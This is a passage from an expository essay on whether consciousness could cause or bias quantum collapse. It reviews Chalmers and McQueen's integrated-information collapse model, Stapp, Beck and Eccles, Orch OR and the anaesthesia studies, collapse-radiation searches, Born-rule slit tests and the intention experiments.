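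In 2016 physicists built a quantum gate that swaps two bits only if a third bit is 1, and put it into a superposition of swapping and not swapping. This does not refute the theory, because the two bits do not feed back into each other and so seem to have no integrated information. But Chalmers and McQueen say it would be "foolhardy" to bet against larger superpositions in quantum computers. If one of those superpositions involved different Q-shapes, Chalmers and McQueen would have to slow the collapse, set a minimum Φ for consciousness or choose another theory of consciousness.

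McQueen has since found the test harder to interpret. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (McQueen, Durham and Müller 2023) describes a possible version with two photons in crossed loops of optical cable. The direction of each photon's polarisation represents 0 or 1. If the photons are the units, each keeps its own polarisation and there is no integration, but if the units are two places along the cable, the places swap states and the system counts as conscious. McQueen and colleagues favour places over photons, using the theory's principle that the description with more integration is the real one. That principle is a strange basis for a law of physics, since the photons do the same thing on either description.

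They also found that the rate of collapse cannot depend on differences in experience in a simple way. In the simplest equation, each state has a number, and the collapse rate depends on the gap between the numbers. Suppose 00 has the lowest number. The states 01 and 10 differ from 00 by the same amount, so they must have the same number. But then a superposition of 01 and 10 would never collapse, although their Q-shapes are as far apart as any two in the system.

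Adding more sets of numbers solves this, but the equation soon becomes very complicated. A general rule needs 27 sets for two units with two states each, and 385 for three units with three states each. The 2021 model already allowed for many sets, and its formula gives 96 for a pair of quantum units. The result therefore makes such theories much less simple, but it does not show that they are impossible.

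Under the latest version of integrated information theory, all four states of the pair correspond to the same experience, so a superposition of them would not test the theory. Larger systems would still need complicated equations; one five-unit example has more than 13,000 relations that help define its experience.

This complexity makes a loss of interference hard to interpret, because ordinary decoherence might be responsible. Physicists would need a precise prediction of the collapse rate to distinguish decoherence from collapse. Persistent interference would be easier to interpret, because it would rule out any version of the hypothesis that predicted collapse before then.

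### Two related models

Two other models use integrated information differently:

| Model | What affects the speed of collapse | What becomes definite |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers and McQueen | How different the experiences are | The kind of experience |
| Okon and Sebastián | How much the values of Φ differ | The amount of integrated information |
| Kremnizer and Ranchin | How much integrated information the state has | The positions of particles |

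In *Integrated Information-induced quantum collapse*, Kremnizer and Ranchin (2014) define their own quantum measure of integrated information. Three particles in a superposition of "all 0" and "all 1" score 2, while three unconnected particles score zero. Physicists could compare systems of similar size with different scores to see whether the higher-scoring ones collapse faster. But Kremnizer and Ranchin do not say how much faster, so failing to find collapse would only limit the possible rates.

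Okon and Sebastián object that in quantum mechanics a property like Φ does not always have a definite value, so it cannot always set the rate of collapse. This objection is not decisive, because Kremnizer and Ranchin calculate their measure from the whole quantum state, so it always has a definite value. Their measure is therefore not an ordinary quantum property like position.

In Okon and Sebastián's model, Φ itself becomes definite, and consciousness can be entirely physical. They answer the problem of the green and blue screens by arguing that each colour would affect the surroundings differently, and the surroundings would affect the observer, so the two values of Φ would almost never be exactly equal. Chalmers and McQueen reply that the values could still be equal if the differences in the surroundings did not alter the observer's experience.

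Okon and Sebastián also raise a problem for any theory in which collapse makes experiences definite instead of positions. A person might have one definite perception of a chair in a superposition of two places, rather than being in a superposition of two perceptions. Because the perception is already definite, collapse would not remove this state. They suggest that evolution favoured brains that track definite positions, because a brain that switched at random between ways of perceiving objects would gather less reliable information. Theories in which positions collapse do not need this explanation.

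### Accounts that need no observer

Physicists have several ways to solve the measurement problem without consciousness.

According to the many-worlds interpretation, the Schrödinger equation always holds and collapse never happens, so one version of Anna sees L and another sees R. Defenders of this interpretation must explain what a 36% probability means if both results occur.

In pilot-wave theory, which David Bohm developed in 1952, the electron always has a definite position and a wave guides its motion. The pointer's particles also have definite positions, so the pointer indicates one letter. The results seem random only because nobody knows the exact starting positions.

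A third approach keeps collapse but gives it a physical cause. In 1986 Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed that every particle occasionally collapses to a definite position by itself. At their suggested rate, a single particle collapses about once in 300 million years. In a pointer with 10²³ particles, one would collapse about every ten-millionth of a second, and a single collapse would make the whole pointer's position definite. Roger Penrose instead attributes collapse to gravity, and he and Stuart Hameroff argue that collapse produces consciousness, not the reverse.

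Physical collapse usually adds a little energy, which would slowly warm matter, and experimenters can look for this warming. Chalmers and McQueen mention a suggestion to set limits on it using a German cave that stays at 9 °C all year. Similar limits would apply to their own theory, but finding them in a living brain would be much harder.

Carroll concludes from these alternatives that the measurement problem is not, by itself, evidence against physicalism. Chalmers and McQueen agree that nobody has to give consciousness a role, and both have considerable sympathy for many worlds. But they say that if having rivals were a reason to reject an interpretation, it would be a reason to reject all of them. That is a fair defence of their theory, but it doesn't undermine Carroll's conclusion, because even if something must explain why measurements have single results, it need not be a mind.

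### Does quantum mechanics favour dualism anyway?

In *Quantum Mechanics and Dualism*, the philosopher Jeffrey Barrett says dualism is useful with or without collapse. He says that in a theory with collapse, a strong form of dualism provides a natural rule for when it happens. In a theory without collapse, dualism can explain why an observer has a definite experience even if the physical state contains no definite result. Anna's brain could remain in a superposition of seeing L and seeing R while her non-physical mind saw only one.

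In *A Quantum-Mechanical Argument for Mind–Body Dualism*, Barrett goes further, arguing that any version of quantum mechanics that meets some fairly weak explanatory requirements needs a strong dualism. The main difficulty is the "preferred basis problem". A theory that gives measurements single results must say which property becomes definite, because a state can be definite in one respect and superposed in another. For example, an electron whose spin definitely points sideways is also in a superposition of spin up and spin down. If the property that becomes definite is experience, the theory directly explains why people always have definite experiences.

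Barrett's conclusion depends on his requirements, and he accepts that dropping some of them may avoid dualism about the mind. But he warns that doing so may require a dualism of two physical things, which he considers at least as objectionable as dualism about the mind. Pilot-wave theory seems to be an example, since it includes both particles and a wave. A physicalist can reasonably disagree with his comparison, because two physical things that obey exact equations are easier to study than a mind whose connection with matter nobody has specified.

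Even if Barrett is right, quantum mechanics would not necessarily support interactionism. In the version without collapse, Anna's mind has a definite experience while her brain continues to obey the Schrödinger equation, so her mind makes no difference to what her body does.

### Interference with larger objects

If size or mass caused rapid collapse, large enough objects would stop showing interference. Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues (2025), in *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats*, tested clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms, with an average mass of 172,000 daltons (one dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom). In 2019 the record was a molecule of about 2,000 atoms.

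The clusters were about 8 nanometres wide and flew at 160 metres per second through three gratings of ultraviolet laser light, nearly a metre apart. Each grating had bright stripes every 133 nanometres. The bright stripes of the first grating removed clusters from the beam, leaving only those that passed through the narrow dark gaps. Quantum mechanics predicts that after a cluster is confined in this way, its possible positions spread out, here to more than ten times its width. The second grating altered the resulting waves. The experimenters then moved the third grating sideways and counted how many clusters got through.

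Ordinary particles can also make striped shadows, so the regular rise and fall in the count did not prove interference. To test for it, Pedalino and colleagues varied the power of the second laser and measured how the contrast of the stripes changed. They reduced both the quantum prediction and the prediction for ordinary particles by 22% to allow for vibration and other imperfections. The results matched the quantum prediction and clearly differed from the one for ordinary particles.

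The experimenters also saw stripes with clusters of 400,000 to 1,000,000 daltons. Quantum and classical mechanics predict almost the same pattern for clusters this heavy, so these stripes are not evidence of superposition. The experimenters calculate that they could distinguish the two predictions above a million daltons by slowing the clusters to about 25 metres per second.

The sodium result sets the strictest limits so far on a broad class of theories that add collapse to the Schrödinger equation. According to the University of Vienna's *Record in Quantum Macroscopicity*, electrons in a similar experiment would have to stay in superposition for 80 million years to set the same limits that the sodium clusters set in a hundredth of a second.

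The result does not rule out the 1986 collapse theory with its original collapse rate. A cluster contains about 172,000 protons and neutrons and spends about 12 milliseconds between the first and third gratings. At that rate, the chance that any of them collapses in that time is about 2 in 10 trillion, so nearly every cluster would show normal interference.

The sodium-cluster experiment is even weaker evidence about the role of consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen thought that the earlier 2,000-atom experiments counted against any panpsychist theory in which superpositions of position collapse quickly, and the sodium clusters strengthen that case. But if collapse requires a difference in experience, a lump of sodium in two places would trigger it only if the lump was conscious and its experience depended on where it was.

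According to BBC Science Focus' *The world's biggest Schrödinger's cat just pushed quantum physics to the limit* (2026), the team is working on sending biological particles through the same apparatus. Small viruses have roughly the right mass, but few people think they are conscious, so interference would again be compatible with Wigner's proposal. The most direct test would isolate a person, put them into a superposition of two experiences and look for interference. Finding it would show that human consciousness had not caused collapse. Chalmers and McQueen admit that this test may never be possible, and suggest simulating a brain on a quantum computer instead. If the simulation showed interference, a defender of Wigner's proposal could still say that only biological brains cause collapse.

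### What the mind would control

Suppose Anna is deciding which hand to raise, and her brain has an amplitude of 0.6 for choosing the left and 0.8 for choosing the right. On Chalmers and McQueen's theory, her consciousness makes the state collapse, and she then has a definite experience of choosing one hand. But the Born rule still gives the left hand a 36% chance, so her consciousness ensures that one of the choices happens without making either more likely.

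Chalmers and McQueen consider the objection that causing collapse would give consciousness only a "dice-rolling role", and they accept most of it. In a world without experience, the brain states that accompany experience in ours could trigger collapse by themselves, and people would behave the same. No experiment could distinguish that world from ours. Chalmers and McQueen reply that consciousness could still cause collapse in our world. Their reply resembles Goff's point about computer hardware, that something can cause a result even if something else could have produced the same one.

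Giving consciousness this role also does not solve the epiphenomenalists' problem of explaining why experiences suit behaviour so well. The rate of collapse depends only on how different two experiences are, so if pleasant and unpleasant feelings were swapped, states would collapse at the same rates and with the same probabilities for each outcome.

The mind would have to trigger collapse and also change the odds of its outcomes for the unpleasantness of pain to make people more likely to avoid it. Chalmers and McQueen mention the possibility that experiences of choosing make intelligent actions more likely than the Born rule predicts. They do not find this especially attractive, because it gives up the rule's simplicity.

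## Could a mind bias quantum outcomes in the brain?

To make a wise choice more likely than a foolish one, a mind would have to change the odds of quantum outcomes, not just trigger collapse. Carroll writes the general form of a rule that would allow this as:

p(a) = f(ψₐ, Mₐ)

Here p(a) is the probability of outcome a, ψₐ is its amplitude, and Mₐ is some mental feature of the situation, such as how much a person wants that outcome. In the Born rule, f is the squared length of ψₐ and Mₐ plays no part. Under the new rule, a wish could change the rate of certain chemical reactions in a brain, while experiments with unconscious equipment would give the usual results.

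If quantum outcomes in the brain have their usual frequencies and show no other pattern under such a rule, people get the outcomes they want no more often than they would without minds. If people do get them more often, the Born rule fails in brains, which Carroll calls "a wild modification of conventional physics, not merely a loophole within it". As with variable masses and charges, he wants an exact theory, which here means specifying M and f.

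### How many trials would reveal a bias

Suppose again that Anna's brain has an amplitude of 0.6 for raising her left hand and 0.8 for raising her right. Let f multiply the Born probability of the hand she wants by 1 + b, then rescale both probabilities so they add up to 100%. If she wants the left hand and b is 0.1, the left hand's value becomes 0.36 × 1.1 = 0.396 and the right's stays at 0.64. Dividing by the total of 1.036 gives the left hand a 38.2% chance instead of 36%.

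The table shows how many such decisions an experimenter would need to record to have a 90% chance of detecting the bias, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no bias.

| Strength of the bias, b | Chance of the left hand when she wants it | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | About 90 |
| 0.1 | 38.2% | 4,900 |
| 0.01 | 36.23% | 460,000 |
| 0.001 | 36.023% | 46 million |

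Detecting a bias ten times weaker takes about a hundred times as many decisions. The calculation also assumes that the experimenter knows the amplitudes and can set them to the same values each time. Physicists can do this with photons but not with a brain.

A mind that could bias quantum outcomes might also be able to send signals faster than light, which would conflict with relativity. Physicists can link two electrons so that their spins always turn out opposite, with each electron having a 50% chance of "up". If Anna could raise her electron's chance of "up" to 60% by wishing, Ben's electron would come out "down" 60% of the time, however far away he was. With enough pairs, Ben could learn what Anna had wished before light from her could reach him. The Born rule prevents such signals, so anyone proposing a modified rule would have to explain why minds cannot bias linked particles.

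### Could order hide in normal frequencies?

Papineau argues in *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain* that anything that influences whether a random event happens must change its probability. Gambini and Pullin (2024) disagree in *Quantum panprotopsychism and the structure and subject-summing combination problem*. They point out that each letter has a typical frequency in English, yet people can still write what they like. A series of quantum outcomes might likewise occur with the frequencies quantum mechanics predicts and still carry a meaning that comes from outside physics. They add that this would respect conservation of energy, because the average energy over many measurements stays the same as long as the outcomes follow the usual probabilities.

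The comparison with English works only if one counts single letters. About 9% of letters in English text are *t* and 6% are *h*. If the letters came in random order, "th" would make up about 0.5% of neighbouring pairs, but it makes up more than 3%. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for sequences of outcomes as well as for single ones, so a physicist who counted pairs of outcomes would soon notice a pattern like those in English.

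A message in a good code would not contain such patterns. But Anna's body would have to decode the message to act on it, so the key would have to be in her brain. Anyone who compared the outcomes with the key would find a match that the Born rule does not predict.

Gambini and Pullin also say that the argument for completeness is circular. An outcome with no physical cause is random only if nothing non-physical chose it, so physicists who call individual outcomes random are assuming what the argument is supposed to show. They are right that one cannot infer from a frequency of 36% that nothing chose the individual outcomes.

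If completeness is a claim about chances, it implies that someone who already knew the physical state could not predict outcomes any better by also knowing what a non-physical mind intended. Experimenters could in principle test this by recording intentions in advance. If the intentions improved the predictions, completeness would be false. If they did not, something might still be choosing every outcome, but it would not be helping people do what they intend.

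### Beck and Eccles on transmitter release

*Consciousness and Energy Processing in Neural Systems* recounts that in the 1990s Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed that quantum tunnelling plays a role in intended actions. In tunnelling, a particle gets through an energy barrier that it could not cross under classical physics. Beck and Eccles suggested that a synapse releases a packet of transmitter when a very light particle tunnels through a barrier, and that an intention to move briefly raises the chance of this at many synapses at once.

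The particle has to be light because heat hides quantum effects in heavier ones. Beck and Eccles compared a particle's quantum wavelength at body temperature with a distance of 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom. The two are equal at this mass:

m = h² / (d² × kT)

With Planck's constant h, d = 0.1 nanometres and kT at body temperature, the mass limit m is about six times the mass of a proton. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński call this limit a serious underestimate and note that much larger molecules can show quantum behaviour. Even so, a transmitter packet has the mass of more than ten million protons, so Beck and Eccles needed a small trigger for its release.

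Even if such a trigger exists, tunnelling gives only a probability of neurotransmitter release. Beck and Eccles separately claim that an intention raises this probability, which would modify the Born rule, but they give no formula for how much a given intention changes it. Eccles believed in a non-physical mind, so this is a form of interactionism, although an emergentist could adopt the same mechanism.

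### Stapp on attention

The physicist Henry Stapp tried to give the mind a role without changing the odds of any single collapse. *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (Tegmark, 1999) summarises how Stapp thought superpositions arise in the brain. A brain can settle into a huge number of stable patterns of activity, and small differences at a few synapses can determine which one it settles into. Those differences depend on the positions of a few calcium atoms, which may be in superposition, so the brain should develop into a superposition of many patterns.

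In Stapp's theory, the mind asks the brain a yes-or-no question, such as whether it is in the pattern of activity for raising the left arm. A collapse of the quantum state determines the answer, with probabilities given by the Born rule. Paying attention means asking the same question repeatedly and rapidly. This holds the pattern in place long enough for the arm to rise, through the same quantum Zeno effect that would prevent a constantly observed brain from waking up.

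In Stapp's proposal, each answer to the mind's questions obeys the Born rule, but physics would still be incomplete, because how long the pattern lasts depends on how often the mind asks, and no physical law in the theory determines that. The proposal therefore needs a new law about when minds ask their questions.

The Zeno effect also works only while the chance of leaving a state grows with the square of time. Suppose a pattern has a 10% chance of breaking up within a millisecond. If that chance grows with the square of time, it is only 0.1% in the first tenth of a millisecond, so if the mind asks ten evenly spaced questions, the pattern has a 99% chance of surviving the millisecond. If the chance instead grows in proportion to time, it is about 1% in each tenth, and the pattern has about a 90% chance of surviving however often the mind asks.

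Decoherence normally turns the first kind of growth into the second. Tegmark calculated how quickly it would destroy a nerve cell's superposition of firing and resting. About a million sodium ions would each be both inside and outside the membrane, in positions about 10 nanometres apart. The wavelength of a water molecule or another ion is about 0.03 nanometres, so a single collision would reveal which side an ion is on. One ion could stay in superposition for about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. With a million ions, the whole superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a nerve cell takes at least 10⁻⁴ seconds to fire.

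Stapp held that decoherence does not undermine his mechanism. In 2015 Danko Georgiev tested this with computer simulations of an electron moving within an ion channel. The Zeno effect failed whenever the mind's questions were further apart than the decoherence time. To sustain the effect on Tegmark's decoherence figures, the mind would have to ask roughly 10²⁰ questions a second.

Decoherence is less of a problem for Beck and Eccles's proposal, because a modified Born rule could still favour one outcome after the possible outcomes had stopped interfering with each other.

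### Penrose and Hameroff on microtubules

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose bases his theory of gravity-induced collapse on general relativity. An object in two places at once would curve space and time in two different ways, and Penrose argues that this combination is unstable and lasts for about:

t = ħ/E

E is a gravitational energy that measures how much the two arrangements of mass differ. More mass or a greater separation usually makes E larger and the collapse faster.

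Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff apply this idea to microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help cells keep their shape. They call their theory "orchestrated objective reduction", or Orch OR. In its early versions, according to *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025), each tubulin could be in a superposition of two shapes. In the theory, many tubulins act together as a quantum computer until E is large enough for collapse, and each collapse produces a moment of experience.

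*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that Penrose and Hameroff first set t at 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm of 40 cycles a second. This requires about 20 billion tubulins, as many as a few thousand nerve cells contain. In 2014 they began to use much shorter times, such as a ten-millionth of a second. A superposition that brief is easier to preserve but requires roughly 10¹⁵ tubulins.

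Gravity-induced collapse is new physics, but it is not a law about minds, since it would apply to a rock in two places at once as well as to a brain. Carroll says Orch OR explains experience no better than any other purely physical account. Ma and Wang similarly find no rule in it for determining which collapse would feel like seeing red. Some supporters reply that spacetime itself contains simple ingredients of experience, a view closer to Russellian monism than to strong emergence.

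Penrose believes that human understanding involves something no computer could do, and that collapse in microtubules provides it. Hameroff (2012) uses the theory to defend free will in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will*. If these collapses favour outcomes that make sense, the probabilities of those outcomes must differ from the ones the Born rule gives, and Penrose and Hameroff have not said by how much.

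### How long could a microtubule stay in superposition?

Tegmark calculated that a microtubule would lose its superposition in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. He considered a kink, a disturbance with a charge of about a thousand electrons, in a superposition of two positions at least 24 nanometres apart. A single nearby ion would be enough to destroy it.

Hagan and colleagues reply that Orch OR involves no such kink. Its tubulins change shape, and this need only move their atomic nuclei by about the width of a nucleus, some ten million times less than the distance Tegmark used. Tubulin also has a positive and a negative end whose effects partly cancel, and the surrounding water weakens electric forces. With these changes, Tegmark's formula gives superpositions lasting between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ seconds. Hagan and colleagues suggest that ordered water and a protein gel around the microtubules could extend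 this to between a hundredth and a tenth of a second. They also object that under Tegmark's formula, superpositions become shorter-lived as the temperature falls, the opposite of what experimenters see.

They are right that Tegmark analysed a different process. But their calculation uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, while a collapse after 25 milliseconds needs 20 billion of them in superposition together. Each extra tubulin is another place where nearby ions can destroy the superposition. Even if its lifetime is divided only by the square root of the number of tubulins, 10⁻⁴ seconds becomes less than a billionth of a second. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives other estimates, of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, depending on how the microtubule interacts with its surroundings.

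Tegmark also has an argument that doesn't depend on the details of microtubules. Nerve cells lose their superpositions almost at once. If a better-protected quantum system affected what those cells did, they would pass information about it to their surroundings, and it would lose its superposition too. Hagan and colleagues agree that superpositions of firing and resting cells are unlikely. They suggest that microtubules alternate between computing in isolation and communicating with the rest of the cell.

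### Microtubules and anaesthesia

Defenders of Orch OR now rely largely on evidence from anaesthetics. If consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, drugs that cause unconsciousness should disturb those processes. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* reports an experiment in which energy from light travelled along microtubules in solution. The energy moved 6.6 nanometres on average, but only 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang say that it lasted about 10⁻⁸ seconds and that its movement is hard to explain without quantum effects. But 10⁻⁸ seconds is more than a million times shorter than 25 milliseconds, and moving absorbed light is not the same as keeping billions of proteins in superposition. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* says that nobody has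 demonstrated quantum processing in the microtubules of a living animal.

*Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on eight rats. The researchers gave the rats isoflurane on several days and timed how long each took to lose the reflex of turning over when placed on its back. They then injected epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and repeated the test over the following weeks. After the drug, the rats took an average of 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex. The people timing them did not know which injections contained the drug.

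All the tests with the drug came after those without it, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. Khan and colleagues estimated that this could explain at most 40 of the 69 seconds. But in a separate group of four rats that never received the drug, the time also rose by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions. Those sessions were spread over a longer period, so the match does not prove that tolerance caused the main result. A group of untreated rats tested on the same schedule would have been a much better check.

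The mouse study *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* did use such a group. Twelve mice received a related drug, epothilone D, every day for two weeks, and twelve others received salt water. The drug made the mice more sensitive. Half of them lost the reflex at 0.75% isoflurane, compared with 0.97% in the other group. The closely related drug in the rat study had the opposite effect. Ma and Wang nevertheless say the mouse study broadly replicated the rat result, and *Conscious active inference II*, which comes from the same laboratory as the rat study, calls it a dramatic confirmation. The mouse study does suggest that drugs acting on microtubules can change the effects of anaesthetics.

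Neither result would show that quantum effects are involved. Microtubules carry supplies along nerve cells, so a drug that alters them could affect anaesthesia through classical processes. Isoflurane also acts on other targets. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, researchers changed one building block of a calcium channel so that isoflurane no longer activated it, and the mice became resistant to the anaesthetic. Testing Orch OR requires a prediction that a classical account doesn't make. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* proposes measuring whether anaesthetics weaken the light that groups of tubulins emit together, in proportion to each drug's strength. This would test for a quantum effect in microtubules, but it wouldn't show that experience depends on that effect.

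### The search for radiation from collapse

Physicists have tested one version of gravity-induced collapse without using a brain. The physicist Lajos Diósi independently derived Penrose's formula for t, but he also added an equation for how the collapse happens. In Diósi's theory, random collapses constantly give every particle slight jolts, and charged particles give off radiation when jolted.

In *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse* (2021), Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues looked for this radiation in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where a mountain blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They surrounded a germanium detector with 62 kilograms of very pure copper and collected data for about 62 days. They recorded 576 events in the energy range they analysed, compared with the 506 they expected from ordinary radioactivity.

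The prediction depends on R₀, the distance over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. In this experiment, the expected number of extra events was about 1.8 × 10⁻²⁹/R₀³, with R₀ in metres. Penrose had suggested setting R₀ to the quantum spread of a nucleus, which is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the germanium crystal. This gives over 140,000 extra events, far more than the 70 in the data. Donadi and colleagues concluded that R₀ must be more than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres.

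In *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (2026), Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues report that the XENONnT dark matter detector has since raised this limit to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The team, which includes Diósi and other members of the original experiment, warns against claims that these results refute gravity-induced collapse in general. The experiments rule out Penrose's value of R₀ combined with Diósi's equation. Penrose has no equation for the collapse, so his theory does not predict radiation, and nobody has yet tested his formula for t. In 2022 Maaneli Derakhshani and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the Gran Sasso experiment, concluded that Orch OR is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest version of gravity-related collapse.

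### Testing the Born rule with slits

Physicists have tested the Born rule itself by sending light through three slits. They measure how much light reaches a detector with all three open, with each pair open and with each slit open alone. If the amplitudes for the three routes are A, B and C, squaring their sum gives:

|A + B + C|² = |A + B|² + |A + C|² + |B + C|² − |A|² − |B|² − |C|²

If all three amplitudes equal 1, the left side is 9 and the right side is 4 + 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 − 1, which is also 9. If probability depended on the cube of the amplitude, the left side would be 27 and the right side 21. So a mismatch in the measurements would show the rule is wrong.

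In 2010 Urbasi Sinha and colleagues found no departure from the quantum prediction larger than about 1% of the ordinary interference between pairs of slits. By 2017 Thomas Kauten and colleagues had lowered that limit to less than a ten-thousandth, using light that could take up to five paths. That year Joseph Cotter and colleagues sent large dye molecules through single, double and triple slits, and found that fewer than one in a hundred departed from the prediction.

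These experiments strongly support squaring the amplitude to get the probability when M is absent. They do not test whether a mind can change that probability, because nobody's wishes had anything to do with where the photons and molecules went.

### Experiments on intention

Other researchers tested whether people could influence quantum or electronic devices by thought. At Princeton, Robert Jahn's group spent twelve years running such tests with a machine that produced random 0s and 1s from electronic noise. Each trial counted the 1s among 200 digits, so the expected average was 100. When volunteers tried to raise the count, the average over about 840,000 trials was 100.026, and when they tried to lower it, the average was 99.984. The difference was small, but one at least that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand such experiments.

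The Princeton group then repeated the experiment with laboratories in Freiburg and Giessen, using 227 volunteers. Each of the three laboratories ran 250 sessions of 3,000 trials. Volunteers were told to raise the count in a third of the trials, lower it in another third and leave it alone in the rest. If the original effect had been real, the groups would have had about a 95% chance of finding a significant difference. They found a difference about a tenth as large as before, which was not significant. They also reported unusual patterns within the data, but people who look for enough patterns in random numbers will find some by chance.

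In 2006 Holger Bösch and colleagues combined 380 studies of this kind. They found a very small overall effect, but smaller studies reported larger effects, as one would expect if researchers tended to publish only their successes. In 2018 Markus Maier and colleagues tested 12,571 people online using a quantum random number generator. Their result was about ten times more probable if intention had no effect than if it had the effect they had predicted.

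In 2012, Dean Radin and colleagues reported that a double-slit interference pattern became slightly weaker when people directed their attention towards the slits. They tested 137 people in 250 sessions and found no effect in another 250 sessions with nobody present. Jan Walleczek and Nikolaus von Stillfried later commissioned Radin to repeat the experiment under stricter rules, with 10,000 trials. The new data did not confirm the original result. One comparison also showed a statistically significant effect when nobody was taking part, so the apparatus or the analysis could produce false positives.

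These studies involved conscious people, but the quantum or electronic events took place in machines outside their bodies. The studies' failure counts against a general power of thought over chance, but Beck and Eccles, Stapp, and Penrose and Hameroff could all accept it, because their theories concern events inside a person's own nerve cells.

An experiment on vision could come closer. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues found that people could sometimes detect a single photon, though they correctly identified when it arrived only 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Paul Kwiat's group has proposed sending photons in a superposition of two paths, one to the left side of the retina and one to the right. People could try to make the photon appear on one side and report where they saw it. If they told the sides apart only as well as Tinsley's volunteers judged the arrival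 time, a mind that raised the chance of one side from 50% to 60% would shift the reports by only about 0.3 percentage points. Detecting that shift would take about 250,000 trials, and the experiment would still test an event in the eye rather than a decision in the brain.
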